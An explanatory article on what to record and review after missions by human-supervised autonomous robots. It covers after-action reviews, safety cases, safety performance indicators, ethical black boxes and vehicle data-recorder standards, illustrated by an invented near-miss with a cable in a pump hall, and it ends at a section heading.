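# Recording and reviewing evidence after missions by human-supervised autonomous systems

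## What is a post-mission record for, and who uses it?

A human-supervised autonomous system makes and carries out its own decisions while a person watches and can step in. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) describe four such designs, which they presented to six British regulatory and assurance bodies at a workshop in 2024. One ground vehicle patrols railway lines for landslips and overgrown vegetation. Another takes photographs inside a room containing radioactive material. Two underwater robots map the poles of a pier and pinch them at several heights to test whether they are sound. A drone flies between GPS points, finds fires and sprays them, and its ground station can start, stop or override its tasks.

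The supervisor is the person who watches one or more of these machines and can intervene, whether on board or from a distance. A mission is one bounded period of operation with a stated task, such as an inspection, a search or a taxi trip. Data from some machines is available only after the mission ends. With the pier robots, for example, people transfer the data after retrieving the robots. Before the next launch, people can read the logs, compare what they remember, change a procedure or software, and decide whether the machine should go out again. The mission record is everything they keep for that work, including machine logs, the findings of any review, and records of the supervisor's actions, the configuration and the surroundings.

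Two groups read the post-mission record. The crew who ran the mission want to make the next one go better. The engineers who argued that the system was safe enough to use want to know whether their argument still holds. In a small team, the same people may read the record for both purposes.

### A mission that succeeded

In an invented example, one person supervises two inspection robots in a pump hall. A cable hangs low across one robot's route, and the robot drives on without detecting it. The supervisor notices, takes control four seconds before the robot would have hit the cable, and steers around it. Both robots finish their rounds. The mission report lists every inspection point as complete and records no collision or damage.

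Anyone who reads only the outcomes finds nothing wrong, because the report would look the same if the cable had never been there. The difference is the intervention, meaning any act by the supervisor that changes what the system does, and a list of outcomes doesn't include it.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, describe near misses as events with no bad outcome in which somebody detected a safety-relevant failure. They report that airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year into near misses and other minor incidents, often within days or weeks. These investigations depend on somebody having noted the event.

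### Learning from the mission

An after-action review (AAR) is a structured discussion of what the plan called for, what happened, why, and what to keep or change. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes its purpose as helping soldiers discover for themselves what happened and work out how to improve. After the cable mission, the group might ask what made the supervisor look up, whether the supervisor had been focused on the other robot, and whether someone should walk the route before launch. The answers lead to changes for both people and machine, such as a new checklist item, a different way of dividing attention, or a request to the software team.

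*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the practice to two sources. The first is the group interview. During the Second World War, the historian S. L. A. Marshall could not reconstruct battles in the Pacific from official papers, so he gathered the participants straight after the fighting and questioned them together. By the end of the war, historians had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in the European theatre alone. The second is a reaction against how the army ran its exercises. Umpires guessed the result of an assault from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and the senior umpire later lectured the troops on their errors. The troops resented the lecture, and by the early 1970s few people defended it.

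A better record changed how soldiers reviewed training exercises. Researchers at the Army Research Institute put a telescope on every rifle and a number on every helmet. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and called the number out to a controller, and the opponent counted as a casualty. In early trials of such methods, the soldiers met of their own accord to work out what had happened. The first formal after-action review (AAR) methods followed in the mid-1970s. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) explains that soldiers now use AARs in combat as well as in training.

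### Checking the safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. An assurance case is built from claims, which are statements that can be true or false and need support. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving, such as one about how often a hazard occurs.

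Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the rules. Claims, which the notation calls goals, go in rectangles. Circles refer to evidence, and ovals with a letter A hold assumptions. An arrow with a solid head links a claim to whatever supports it, while an arrow with a hollow head attaches context or an assumption. A very small case for the invented robots could look like this:

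| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The two robots can inspect the pump hall without hitting people or equipment. |
| Context | One lit hall with a level floor, and one supervisor for both robots. |
| Sub-claim about stopping | Each robot stops short of any obstacle that its sensors register. |
| Sub-claim about takeover | When a robot does not stop for an obstacle, the supervisor takes over in time. |
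| Assumption | An obstacle that the sensors cannot register lies on a route in at most 1 mission in 100. |
| Evidence | A report of stopping trials with boxes, posts and dummies, in support of the sub-claim about stopping. |

Whoever draws this diagram asserts that the top claim is true if both sub-claims are true in that context and under that assumption. A reader may disagree. The standard states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists questions that the notation leaves open, among them how to treat conflicting evidence. The diagram does make gaps easy to find. Here nothing yet supports the sub-claim about takeover, so GSN would mark it as undeveloped with a hollow diamond underneath. This gap matters because Abeywickrama and colleagues report that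 the workshop discussions called for evidence that operators can effectively intervene, among other things.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In the online GSN vocabulary published by the German research institute fortiss, a defeater can challenge any element of an argument. The 2021 GSN standard shows the challenge as a dashed arrow and puts a cross through whatever is defeated. It also warns that people can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how it was used.

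With the cable, the right target depends on details that only a machine log can supply. Suppose the robot's laser scanner picked up the cable and the software threw the points away as noise. Then a robot failed to stop for an obstacle that its sensors had registered, and the sub-claim about stopping is false as written. The trial report remains accurate, but nobody tried a cable, so it supported less than the engineers thought. Now suppose the scanner's beam passed over the cable and returned nothing. The sub-claim about stopping survives, and the event counts against the assumption that such obstacles are rare. In both versions the supervisor did take over in time, which gives the sub-claim about takeover a little support, with four seconds to spare. (How engineers then amend the argument is a subject of its own.)

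The practice of rechecking a safety case throughout a system's life comes from the British nuclear industry. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, and its wider adoption to the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, described the regulations taking shape after Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha disaster.

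Nuclear operators must keep their safety cases up to date for as long as the plant exists, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes periodic, short-term and reactive reviews. Under its current guide, *Safety cases*, operational experience counts as evidence, and periodic reviews should be no more than ten years apart unless the operator can justify a longer gap. The guide also lists operators, maintainers, supervisors, managers and the technical staff who write the safety case as people who should be able to use it. When ONR announced the guide in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), it said it aimed to return safety cases to documents that people use to run a plant safely, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

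A robot's software and surroundings may change between one mission and the next. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, therefore makes any declaration of assurance depend on continuing work to maintain it, with fresh validation at intervals or after particular events. For automated road vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets a stricter standard that the safety argument should never be invalid after deployment, and it treats field data as the main resource for keeping the argument valid. A safety case that changes with such data is called a dynamic safety case, an idea that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits to Denney and colleagues. All of these approaches depend on a steady supply of records from ordinary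 operation.

### Where the two uses part

For any single event, the crew and the engineers want much the same data. Winfield and colleagues give three questions for accident investigation (what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat), and these are close to the ones soldiers work through in an after-action review. Both groups need to know what the machine sensed and did, when the supervisor acted, which software was running and what the surroundings were like. The crew might neglect the log, but without it a review can turn into an argument about whose memory is right. Engineers also need the supervisor's account, which they might overlook, because the log shows control passing to the supervisor but not whether that person had been tracking the cable for ten seconds or happened to glance up.

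They differ over which missions to keep, and the flight recorder's purpose changed in the same way. Seven Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed between 1952 and 1954, and several broke up at high altitude with no survivors or witnesses. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, David Warren, a fuel chemist in Melbourne, left a meeting about the crashes convinced that the experts had too little data. He proposed recording cockpit voices along with flight data. His prototype of the late 1950s stored four hours of sound, plus eight instrument readings taken four times a second, on steel wire. Australian authorities showed little interest until a Fokker Friendship crashed at Mackay in 1960 and the judge at the inquiry ordered recorders for future aircraft, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*.

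Warren's device erased its recordings unless the aircraft crashed. That made sense for accident investigation, but airlines later found a use for recordings of routine flights. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) describes non-punitive programmes that analyse data from routine operations to find and measure risks. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), specialists had already urged airlines to learn from routine flights instead of accidents.

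An after-action review is too short to cover all of that. Morrison and Meliza give 30 to 45 minutes as the usual length for a platoon, so the leader steers the group towards the events it can learn from. Most of the session should go to the four seconds before the cable, and none to the forty minutes of empty corridor.

Engineers who want to check the assumption about undetectable obstacles also need the record of the empty corridor, because it counts toward exposure, the amount of operation over which they count events, in missions, hours or distance. If the scanner really did miss the cable and the robots have completed only 20 missions, the observed rate is five times the assumed limit of 1 in 100. If they have completed 2,000 missions with no other such obstacle, the rate is a twentieth of that limit. One event is weak evidence in either case, but without the number of missions, engineers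 can't estimate the rate at all. An operator who keeps records only of interesting missions loses that number, and one who keeps records only of missions with damage also loses the cable event.

For the sub-claim about takeover, the denominator is instead the number of demands, meaning occasions when a safeguard was needed, whether or not it worked. Successful takeovers are easy to find because the log records the supervisor's use of the controls. But if the supervisor noticed nothing and the robot slipped under the cable by luck, there is no intervention in the log and no damage to the robot. Nobody knows to bring such an occasion to a review, so engineers can find it only by searching the sensor data of missions that seemed uneventful.

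Records of uneventful missions can also show slow change. Kapusta and colleagues list sensor degradation and shifts in input data among the ways a fielded AI system can drift. A scanner that loses a little range each month may never cause a notable event, but the loss would be clear across a year of records. Engineers can make scanner range a safety performance indicator by setting a threshold for it and tying it to a claim, but only if the crew also saved that measurement on days when nothing went wrong.

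## How do you work out what to record?

A crew will have a year of scanner-range measurements only if somebody decided before the first launch to record scanner range. The usual guidance on safety cases gives engineers little help with that decision. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, by Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, points out that much of this guidance concerns the case that engineers write at design time, and that current practice handles safety in operation much less well. For instance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), covers only work done before deployment.

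One method starts from the safety argument. Engineers take each claim and assumption and ask what observation would show that it was false. Assumptions matter as much as claims. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) trace accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the beginning or became wrong over time. The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems) gives the example of visual sensors that need a minimum level of light. If the safety case assumes that much light, somebody has to measure the light during missions.

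### From a claim to a logged quantity

Before an observation can test a claim, engineers have to decide what to measure, which values are unacceptable, how much operation to measure over, and what the machine must log for the calculation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through these decisions for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the runway centreline. If the network's estimates go bad, a safeguard should disengage it. The claim is that this safeguard works when needed, and a failed disengagement would be evidence against that claim.

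They measure the number of failed disengagements. They base the threshold on assumed test results, in which the safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests and so worked 75% of the time. They ask for performance at least one standard deviation better, about 82.5%, and arrive at a limit of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway and with no crosswind. The aircraft therefore has to log each failed disengagement. Somebody also has to log the light, visibility, wind and runway surface for every taxi operation, because otherwise nobody can tell which operations count towards the ten.

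That limit is looser than it looks, because eight successes in ten is 80%, slightly below the 82.5% they wanted, and ten operations are too few to tell a good safeguard from a poor one. A safeguard that works 75% of the time would stay within the limit in 53% of such runs of ten, and one that works 60% of the time would do so in about one run in six.

The record also has to count the demands on the system, such as a cone in range or a reason to disengage. Otherwise, periods with no demand can be counted as successes. Denney and Pai subtract the failures from the taxi operations and treat the remainder as successful disengagements, which is right only if every operation called for one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* has the same problem. It describes a simulated car that looks for traffic cones, and a camera frame counts against the claim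 if the car misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A frame with no cones in range counts as a success, so an hour of road without cones would raise confidence in cone detection.

The definition of a failure also has to stay fixed. In another of Denney and Pai's examples, operators let the network run for longer before disengaging it because they want to make better use of the runway. Safety specialists call this kind of gradual change practical drift. The log must keep counting failures by the original rule. Otherwise it would omit the failures caused by the looser practice, and a run of uneventful taxiing would hide a growing risk.

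### Listing the challenges in advance

Engineers still have to think of the right observations, and they could easily settle for whatever signals the machine already produces. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose a more systematic search. It uses a dialectic argument, which sets out the case against a claim beside the case for it. In their version, the operational dialectic argument, engineers go through the safety case before deployment and ask what foreseeable event in operation could defeat each element. They write each answer as a challenge claim, a statement that is not true yet but could become true, and name the counter-evidence that would support it. For each piece of counter-evidence, they then define what to monitor, how to judge it, and what value triggers an investigation.

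Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the example of a self-driving car's object-detection component. The claim in the safety case is that the component meets its safety requirement, and the matching challenge is that it does not meet the requirement on the road. The monitor counts pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles across the fleet, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the rate in testing. They chose 10% because the component had comfortably beaten the requirement in the tests. A fleet could exceed the tested rate by that much and still meet the requirement, but the engineers would want to know why their tests had underestimated the rate.

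Other parts of the safety case require records other than sensor data. The test results apply only if the test platform resembles the real car, and a new processor or sensor could change that, so the engineers need reports of changes to the vehicle. They also need the software version, bug reports, incident reports and the date of the last camera calibration, with a trigger at six months. The method links every log entry to a named claim, so anyone who wants to drop an entry can see which claim would no longer be checked. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left case studies by independent engineers for later, so their example shows how the method works but not whether it finds more than an experienced engineer would.

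Missed pedestrians are hard to count because a car that misses one has no detection to log. The simulated car with the cones avoids this problem only because the simulator has the position of every cone. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss the problem for a German project that further developed four existing prototype vehicles. Safety engineers may ask for the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crossing. The vehicle can't measure that directly, so specialists in the perception software may suggest stand-ins, such as the software's own uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed.

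The specialists also work upward from faults they know about, such as glare, a plastic bag over the lens or an overheating computer, which someone reading down from the claims might miss. Schubert and colleagues combine both sets of quantities in one list, remove the duplicates, and give each quantity a description, unit and range of possible values. They do this early in the design. If the engineers can't fit an interface for a signal into the vehicle, nobody can review that signal after a mission.

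### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to keep checking the safety case with safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard at first described these loosely as performance metrics related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs attention. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the same definition from the standard's 2023 edition.

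A general performance measure lacks the threshold or the safety-case claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have no bearing on crashes. Even a measure that seems to be about safety can be insufficient on its own. If one camera misses 1% of objects, nobody can tell whether that is acceptable without knowing how well the other sensors compensate. In the pump hall, inspection points per hour would be a general measure because no claim in the safety case depends on it. The crew may well want to record it anyway.

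An SPI can show that a claim is false, but staying within the threshold doesn't show that the claim is true. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the indicator detects only some of the ways in which a claim can fail.

One event seldom shows whether a claim about a rate is true. Koopman and Kane consider an allowance of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A car that covers 20,000 km a year would take 5,000 years to drive that far, so engineers have to count incidents across the fleet. Suppose the fleet has driven 10 million km and the true rate equals the allowance. The chance of at least one incident is about 1 in 10, so a single incident could easily be the allowed one. The chance of two or more is about 1 in 200, so a second incident should make the engineers doubt the claim.

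Adding up a fleet's kilometres makes sense only if they are comparable. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. The log therefore needs to record exposure, such as distance driven, separately for each software version and set of conditions. UL 4600 likewise requires developers to tie SPI data to the configuration it came from. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, complain that public data such as the US road safety regulator's crash reports lacks figures like miles travelled.

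### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. Leading indicators should give warning before anyone comes to harm, such as failed detections by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends that developers compare predictions from leading indicators with later lagging indicators, and recalibrate. The record must therefore hold both kinds for the same missions, because developers can't tell whether fail-safe activations predict collisions if the two come from different months' missions.

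People use these labels inconsistently, a complaint that ISHN's *Can ANSI/ASSP Z16.1 help you move your safety program forward* attributes to the safety writer Walaski. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* lists interventions by human drivers as lagging, but the takeover in the pump hall could go under either label. It is a late sign for the claim that the robot detects obstacles, because the robot had already failed to detect one, and an early sign for the claim that the robots do not hit equipment. Recording which claim an indicator belongs to is therefore more useful than recording its label.

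### Hazards nobody listed

When engineers derive a log from claims, it contains only what somebody thought of. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, Leveson (2013) argues that warning signs precede every major accident but that people may recognise them only in hindsight. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adds that indicators based on a hazard analysis cover only the causes that the analysis considered. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) doubt that designers can list every uncertainty. The case for recording broadly is that if nobody knows today which signal will matter, the safest course is to save the raw sensor data and decide later.

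Human supervision widens the gap. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), imagine an automatic emergency brake that copes badly with obstacles in tight curves. Drivers habitually slow down in such curves, so years of data reveal no problem, but an autonomous car that used the same brake and took the curves faster would be exposed to the fault. Something similar could happen in the pump hall. If the supervisor always drives the robot by hand past the loading door, the log will show no problems there, even though the robot has never driven that stretch itself. So the log must at least show who was driving, and the engineers should exclude manual stretches from the exposure for any claim about the robot's own driving.

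But saving everything doesn't solve the problem Leveson raises. There are always many odd signals that lead to nothing, and Leveson considers it impossible for people to watch for weak ones among them. Saved laser scans are no easier to watch, and you can't calculate a rate from them unless someone also counted the obstacles.

A sensible compromise has three parts. On every mission, the machine logs the quantities needed to check the claims and assumptions. It also keeps raw data from shortly before and after triggers such as a takeover or a hard stop. Finally, it keeps a random sample of raw data from ordinary operation, because triggers cover only events that somebody foresaw. Choosing the triggers and file formats is part of designing the machine's log.

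If a robot keeps each minute of ordinary driving with a probability of 5%, the random sample will probably miss a hazard that appears once for a few seconds. But a hazard that appears at the same spot on every round has about a 95% chance of being in the sample at least once after 60 rounds. Reviewers can also use the sample to test the triggers. If they go through 300 random minutes and find no undetected obstacle, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of ordinary minutes contain one, provided they would have noticed it.

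Other checks can expose gaps in the list. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) want SPIs to show whether field data looks as expected, which could reveal a change that matches no listed hazard. Selva Kumar (2024) pairs the indicators for an automated vehicle with a separate search for hazardous scenarios. Ratiu and colleagues propose an alarm for losses that occur without warning from any lower-level SPI. The alarm comes too late to prevent the loss, but engineers learn from it that their list was incomplete.

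### The cable, from claim to fields

The small safety case for the pump hall referred to obstacles that the robots' sensors "register", but didn't specify which ones they should register. Suppose the engineers add a testable claim that each robot detects ground obstacles above 5 cm within 3 m. If a robot failed to detect such an obstacle ahead of it, that would show the claim to be false.

The engineers have to clarify the claim's wording when they apply it to the cable, which is 2 cm thick and hangs 20 cm above the floor. They decide that "above 5 cm" refers to the top of any object that the robot would hit, so the cable counts. Then they work out how far the robot was from the cable when the supervisor took over, four seconds before it would have hit. If the robot was moving at 0.5 m per second, it was 2 m away and had already spent two seconds inside the range where it should have detected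 the cable, so the event counts against the claim. At 1 m per second, it was still 4 m away, and the supervisor took over before the claim applied. The log needs to include speed so that the engineers can tell which of these happened.

As worded, the claim allows no failures, so a single cable detected late or missed would refute it. If the engineers expect an occasional miss, they have to write a rate into the claim. Suppose the rest of the safety argument holds with up to 10 late or missed detections per 1,000 obstacles, and the robots had 2 per 1,000 in trials. The engineers choose a threshold between those figures, such as 5, and treat more than 5 failures in the latest 1,000 obstacles as a violation. A robot as good as the ones in the trials would exceed that threshold by chance about 2% of the time. A robot that fails 10 times per 1,000 would exceed it about 93% of the time, so this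 threshold separates good robots from bad ones far better than 2 failures in 10 did.

Engineers can find late detections in the log, because the robot eventually detects the obstacle and they can work back to how far away it was when it came into view. A detection at 2 m is not late if a pump hid the obstacle until then. An obstacle that the robot never detects leaves no detection entry, so engineers have to find it through takeovers, bumps and searches of the raw scans, or by comparing the two robots' maps where their routes overlap.

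| Field | Why the cable calls for it | When to keep it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed, with times | To tell whether the cable was within 3 m at the takeover | Every mission | Both |
| Who was driving, and the time and type of each intervention | To find takeovers and leave manual driving out of the exposure | Every mission | Both |
| Distance at which each obstacle came into view, and at which the robot detected it | To count late detections | Every mission | Assurance |
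| Number of obstacles passed | To turn the count into a rate | Every mission | Assurance |
| Software version, detector settings and last scanner calibration | To avoid pooling missions that are not comparable | Every mission | Assurance |
| Lighting, dust and state of the floor | To check that the hall matched the safety case | Every mission | Both |
| Planned route and pre-launch checks | To see whether a walk along the route would have found the cable | Every mission | Learning |
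| Raw laser scans, including points that the software discarded | To tell a scanner that missed the cable from software that ignored it | Around triggers, plus random minutes | Both |
| Height, thickness and a photograph of the cable | To decide whether the claim covers it | After an event | Both |
| The supervisor's account of noticing the cable | To learn whether the takeover depended on luck | After an event | Both |
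| Who hung the cable there, and why | To stop it from happening again | After an event | Learning |

If the scanner never picked up the cable, no sensor will supply its height and thickness, so somebody has to measure and photograph it before taking it down. A crew in a hurry to clear the route for the next round will probably take it down first unless the procedure forbids it.

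## How should the machine's record be structured and protected?

The robot's scanner produces points, the detection software groups some of them into obstacles, the planner chooses what to do, and the motors turn the wheels. If the log keeps only the last step, engineers can see that the robot drove towards the cable but not which part caused it to. So the record needs a layer for each step, plus layers for the robot's identity, plan and faults.

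| Layer | What it holds | Example from the pump hall |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Serial number, software, settings, calibration | Robot 1, software 4.2, scanner calibrated 12 days ago |
| Plan and limits | Route, task, speed limit, forbidden areas | Inspect 14 points at no more than 0.5 m per second |
| Sensor inputs | Data as the sensors produced it | Laser scans, including points discarded later |
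| Internal estimates | Where the software places the robot and nearby objects | 14.7 m along the route, nothing ahead |
| Decisions and reasons | The chosen action and the rule or score behind it | Continue, because the path is clear |
| Commands | What the software told the motors to do | Straight on at 0.5 m per second |
| Actual motion | What the wheels and the robot did | Moving at 0.5 m per second |
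| Faults and safeguards | Errors, automatic stops and failed attempts to stop | None |

To find a fault, engineers look for the earliest layer that is wrong. For example, if the estimates contain an obstacle but the robot decided to continue, the detection software worked and the fault is in the planner.

Other schemes divide the data similarly. The *Minimum Dataset Specification* from TRL, a British transport research company, sorts automated-vehicle data into four groups: perception, decision, reaction and feedback. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* lists 39 data elements to show what the driving system "saw" and "did". Of those, 25 come from older recording standards, so a driverless vehicle needs additions to the usual record more than a new kind.

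### Commands and actual motion

The log should record both the software's commands and the robot's motion. Suppose a robot hits a pump just after its software ordered a stop. If the log held only commands, the robot would appear to have stopped, and if it held only motion, engineers couldn't tell whether the software never ordered the stop or the brakes failed to carry it out. They need to know which happened because the first fault requires a software change and the second a mechanical repair.

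Wheel sensors can't always confirm that the robot stopped, either. On an oily floor, the wheels can lock while the robot slides, and then the commands and the wheel sensors both indicate a stop. Engineers would need a separate measure of movement over the floor, for example from successive laser scans.

For robots with arms, the same comparison applies to every joint. In their paper on accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues use the example of Pepper, a social robot with 20 motors. They expect its recorder to keep both the control system's commands and samples of the joints' positions, from which investigators can work out the robot's pose.

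### The ethical black box

That recorder later became a draft open standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, chose the name because they think deploying a social robot without one would be irresponsible. The box can be a software module inside the robot's controller or a separate program connected to it. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that the box cannot affect what the robot does. They acknowledge that this rule is a problem for robots that answer users' questions about why they did something, because such a robot would have to read its own box.

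The box contains three types of record:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot. It must give the robot's name and manufacturer, the contact details of a responsible person, and the name and version of the box. The robot's own version number, its serial number and its operator are optional.
- One "data data" record describes the contents of the box. It must give the number of records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
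- All the other records are "robot data", which hold what the robot sensed and did.

The draft requires each robot data record to include its size, the time and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. All the operational fields are optional, including commanded and actual actuator positions, camera frames, sound, battery level, typed or spoken commands, and a code for each decision with space for a reason. A box that recorded only the time would therefore meet the field requirements. The draft's sample record for a small wheeled robot gives the actual angles of both wheels but no commands.

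The draft has no dedicated field for position, software version, mission plan, faults or a laser scanner. Manufacturers can put such data in a free-form field, but two manufacturers would probably do it differently, which would defeat some of the purpose of a standard.

The box holds a fixed number of robot data records and, once full, overwrites the oldest with each new one. The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor values every 2 seconds and a camera frame every 10 seconds, or 36 records a minute. A box that holds 400 records, the number stored in one of the draft's examples, would fill in about 11 minutes. Overwriting works for a crash recorder because the crash usually stops the machine. The inspection robot avoided the cable and continued its round, so a box of that size would have overwritten the records of the event long before anyone came to read them.

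The suggested rate is also too slow for this event. A robot moving at 0.5 m per second travels 1 m between records, and the claim in the safety case depends on whether the cable was within 3 m.

### Robot log files and vehicle standards

Robot developers already use log files that hold far more. In ROS 2, a widely used software framework, the parts of a robot exchange messages on named channels called topics. ROS 2's *Rosbag2* records messages from all topics or a chosen list and can play them back. It can write formats such as MCAP, whose files can include a description of each message's structure, attachments such as calibration data, and metadata such as part numbers.

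MCAP also allows a sequence number on each message. If the numbers jump from 812 to 815, two messages are missing. The ethical black box has no such number, and the draft's sample log shows why one would help. The log lists a "Run" command between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but gives its time as 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt". This is surely a typing error, but a real clock fault could produce the same result, and a reader would then need sequence numbers to work out the order.

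Neither format requires a crew to record anything in particular, so the crew needs its own list of required topics, drawn from the safety case. A recorder also captures only what the components publish. If the detection software discards laser points without publishing a message, the file will contain the scan but no record that points were discarded.

Road-vehicle standards are more specific about content. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), known as J3197, lists the minimum data to record for crashes. According to TRL, this covers the vehicle's location and heading, the braking, gear and steering that the driving system requested, and four images a second marked with the objects it had identified. Because those requests are only commands, investigators get the car's actual motion from its ordinary event data recorder, which SAE expects them to read alongside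 J3197 data.

J3197 has a serious gap for supervised machines. TRL points out that, apart from a passenger's emergency stop, its fields don't show when automated driving started or stopped, or when control was transferred. In the pump hall, these changes are the most important entries in the record.

IEEE (2005) published the first edition of IEEE 1616, its standard for car recorders, to make their output compatible. That edition did not specify which data a recorder should hold. IEEE 1616.1, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023), is closer to what a supervised robot needs. It defines data elements for automated driving and describes a device that stores "timestamped flags" while the automated system drives.

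### Fixed rates, events and buffers

A recorder can take samples at a fixed rate or write an entry whenever something changes. Sampling works well for quantities that vary all the time, such as speed, but poorly for changes of control. TRL notes that a vehicle recorder that samples twice a second can leave up to half a second of doubt about when control passed between driver and machine. At 30 mph, a car travels almost 7 m in that time. TRL suggests recording a time-stamped entry for each change instead.

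Recording only changes has a different weakness, because an hour with no entries could mean either that nothing changed or that the logger failed. The usual remedy is to log a "still running" entry at regular intervals. The pump-hall robots need samples for motion, event entries for control and faults, and these "still running" entries.

Raw video takes up too much space to keep in full, so a recorder can hold the most recent part in memory and save it only when a trigger fires. The choice of trigger determines which events leave a detailed record. J3197's triggers include airbag deployment, rollover, a pedestrian impact and a change in forward speed of more than 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds. TRL calculates that the speed-change trigger requires a deceleration of about 1.13 g and argues for a threshold of 0.5 g in low-speed vehicles. If the inspection robot had hit the cable and come to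 rest in a fifth of a second, the deceleration would have been about 0.25 g, below both thresholds. The supervisor steered around the cable, so there was no impact and only a takeover trigger would have saved the data.

Sources disagree about how far back the buffer should reach. J3197 recommends 5 seconds before the event and up to 250 milliseconds after it, and SAE International adds that no facts show that a longer recording would change a crash analysis. A Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, suggests that it could. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) reports that recorders with a 5-second buffer missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Using recordings of everyday driving, the study also found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in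 90% of cases, and that 12.3 seconds would be enough if intersections were excluded.

The study was about human drivers, so it doesn't show how long a buffer an automated driving system needs, but it is relevant to supervised machines because their supervisors are human. With the robot moving at 0.5 m per second and 2 m from the cable at the takeover, a 5-second buffer starts when the robot was 4.5 m away, which is enough to check detection within 3 m. A 20-second buffer starts at 12 m and is more likely to include the moment when the cable first came into view.

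In a car, a longer buffer needs extra hardware. The recorder holds recent data in memory that loses its contents without power, and a capacitor has to keep the recorder running while it copies the data to permanent memory after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), carmakers and suppliers objected that a 20-second buffer would need more memory and larger capacitors, while a road safety group and an IEEE group replied that the changes were small. The regulator kept the 20 seconds but gave the industry more time. The problem is much smaller for an inspection robot that has just avoided a cable, because it still has its main battery.

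ROS 2 offers a buffer of this kind, called snapshot mode, which saves only what is in memory when it receives a save request. To get 20 seconds before a takeover and 10 seconds after it, the crew could set a 30-second buffer and have the software wait 10 seconds before requesting the save, but a power failure during the wait would erase the buffer. Saving the buffer at once and then continuing to record is safer. The crew also has to account for messages that the robot sends only once, such as the map of the hall. The map would have dropped out of the buffer by the time of the takeover, so ROS 2 has an option to add a copy of such messages to each snapshot.

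### Matching the clocks

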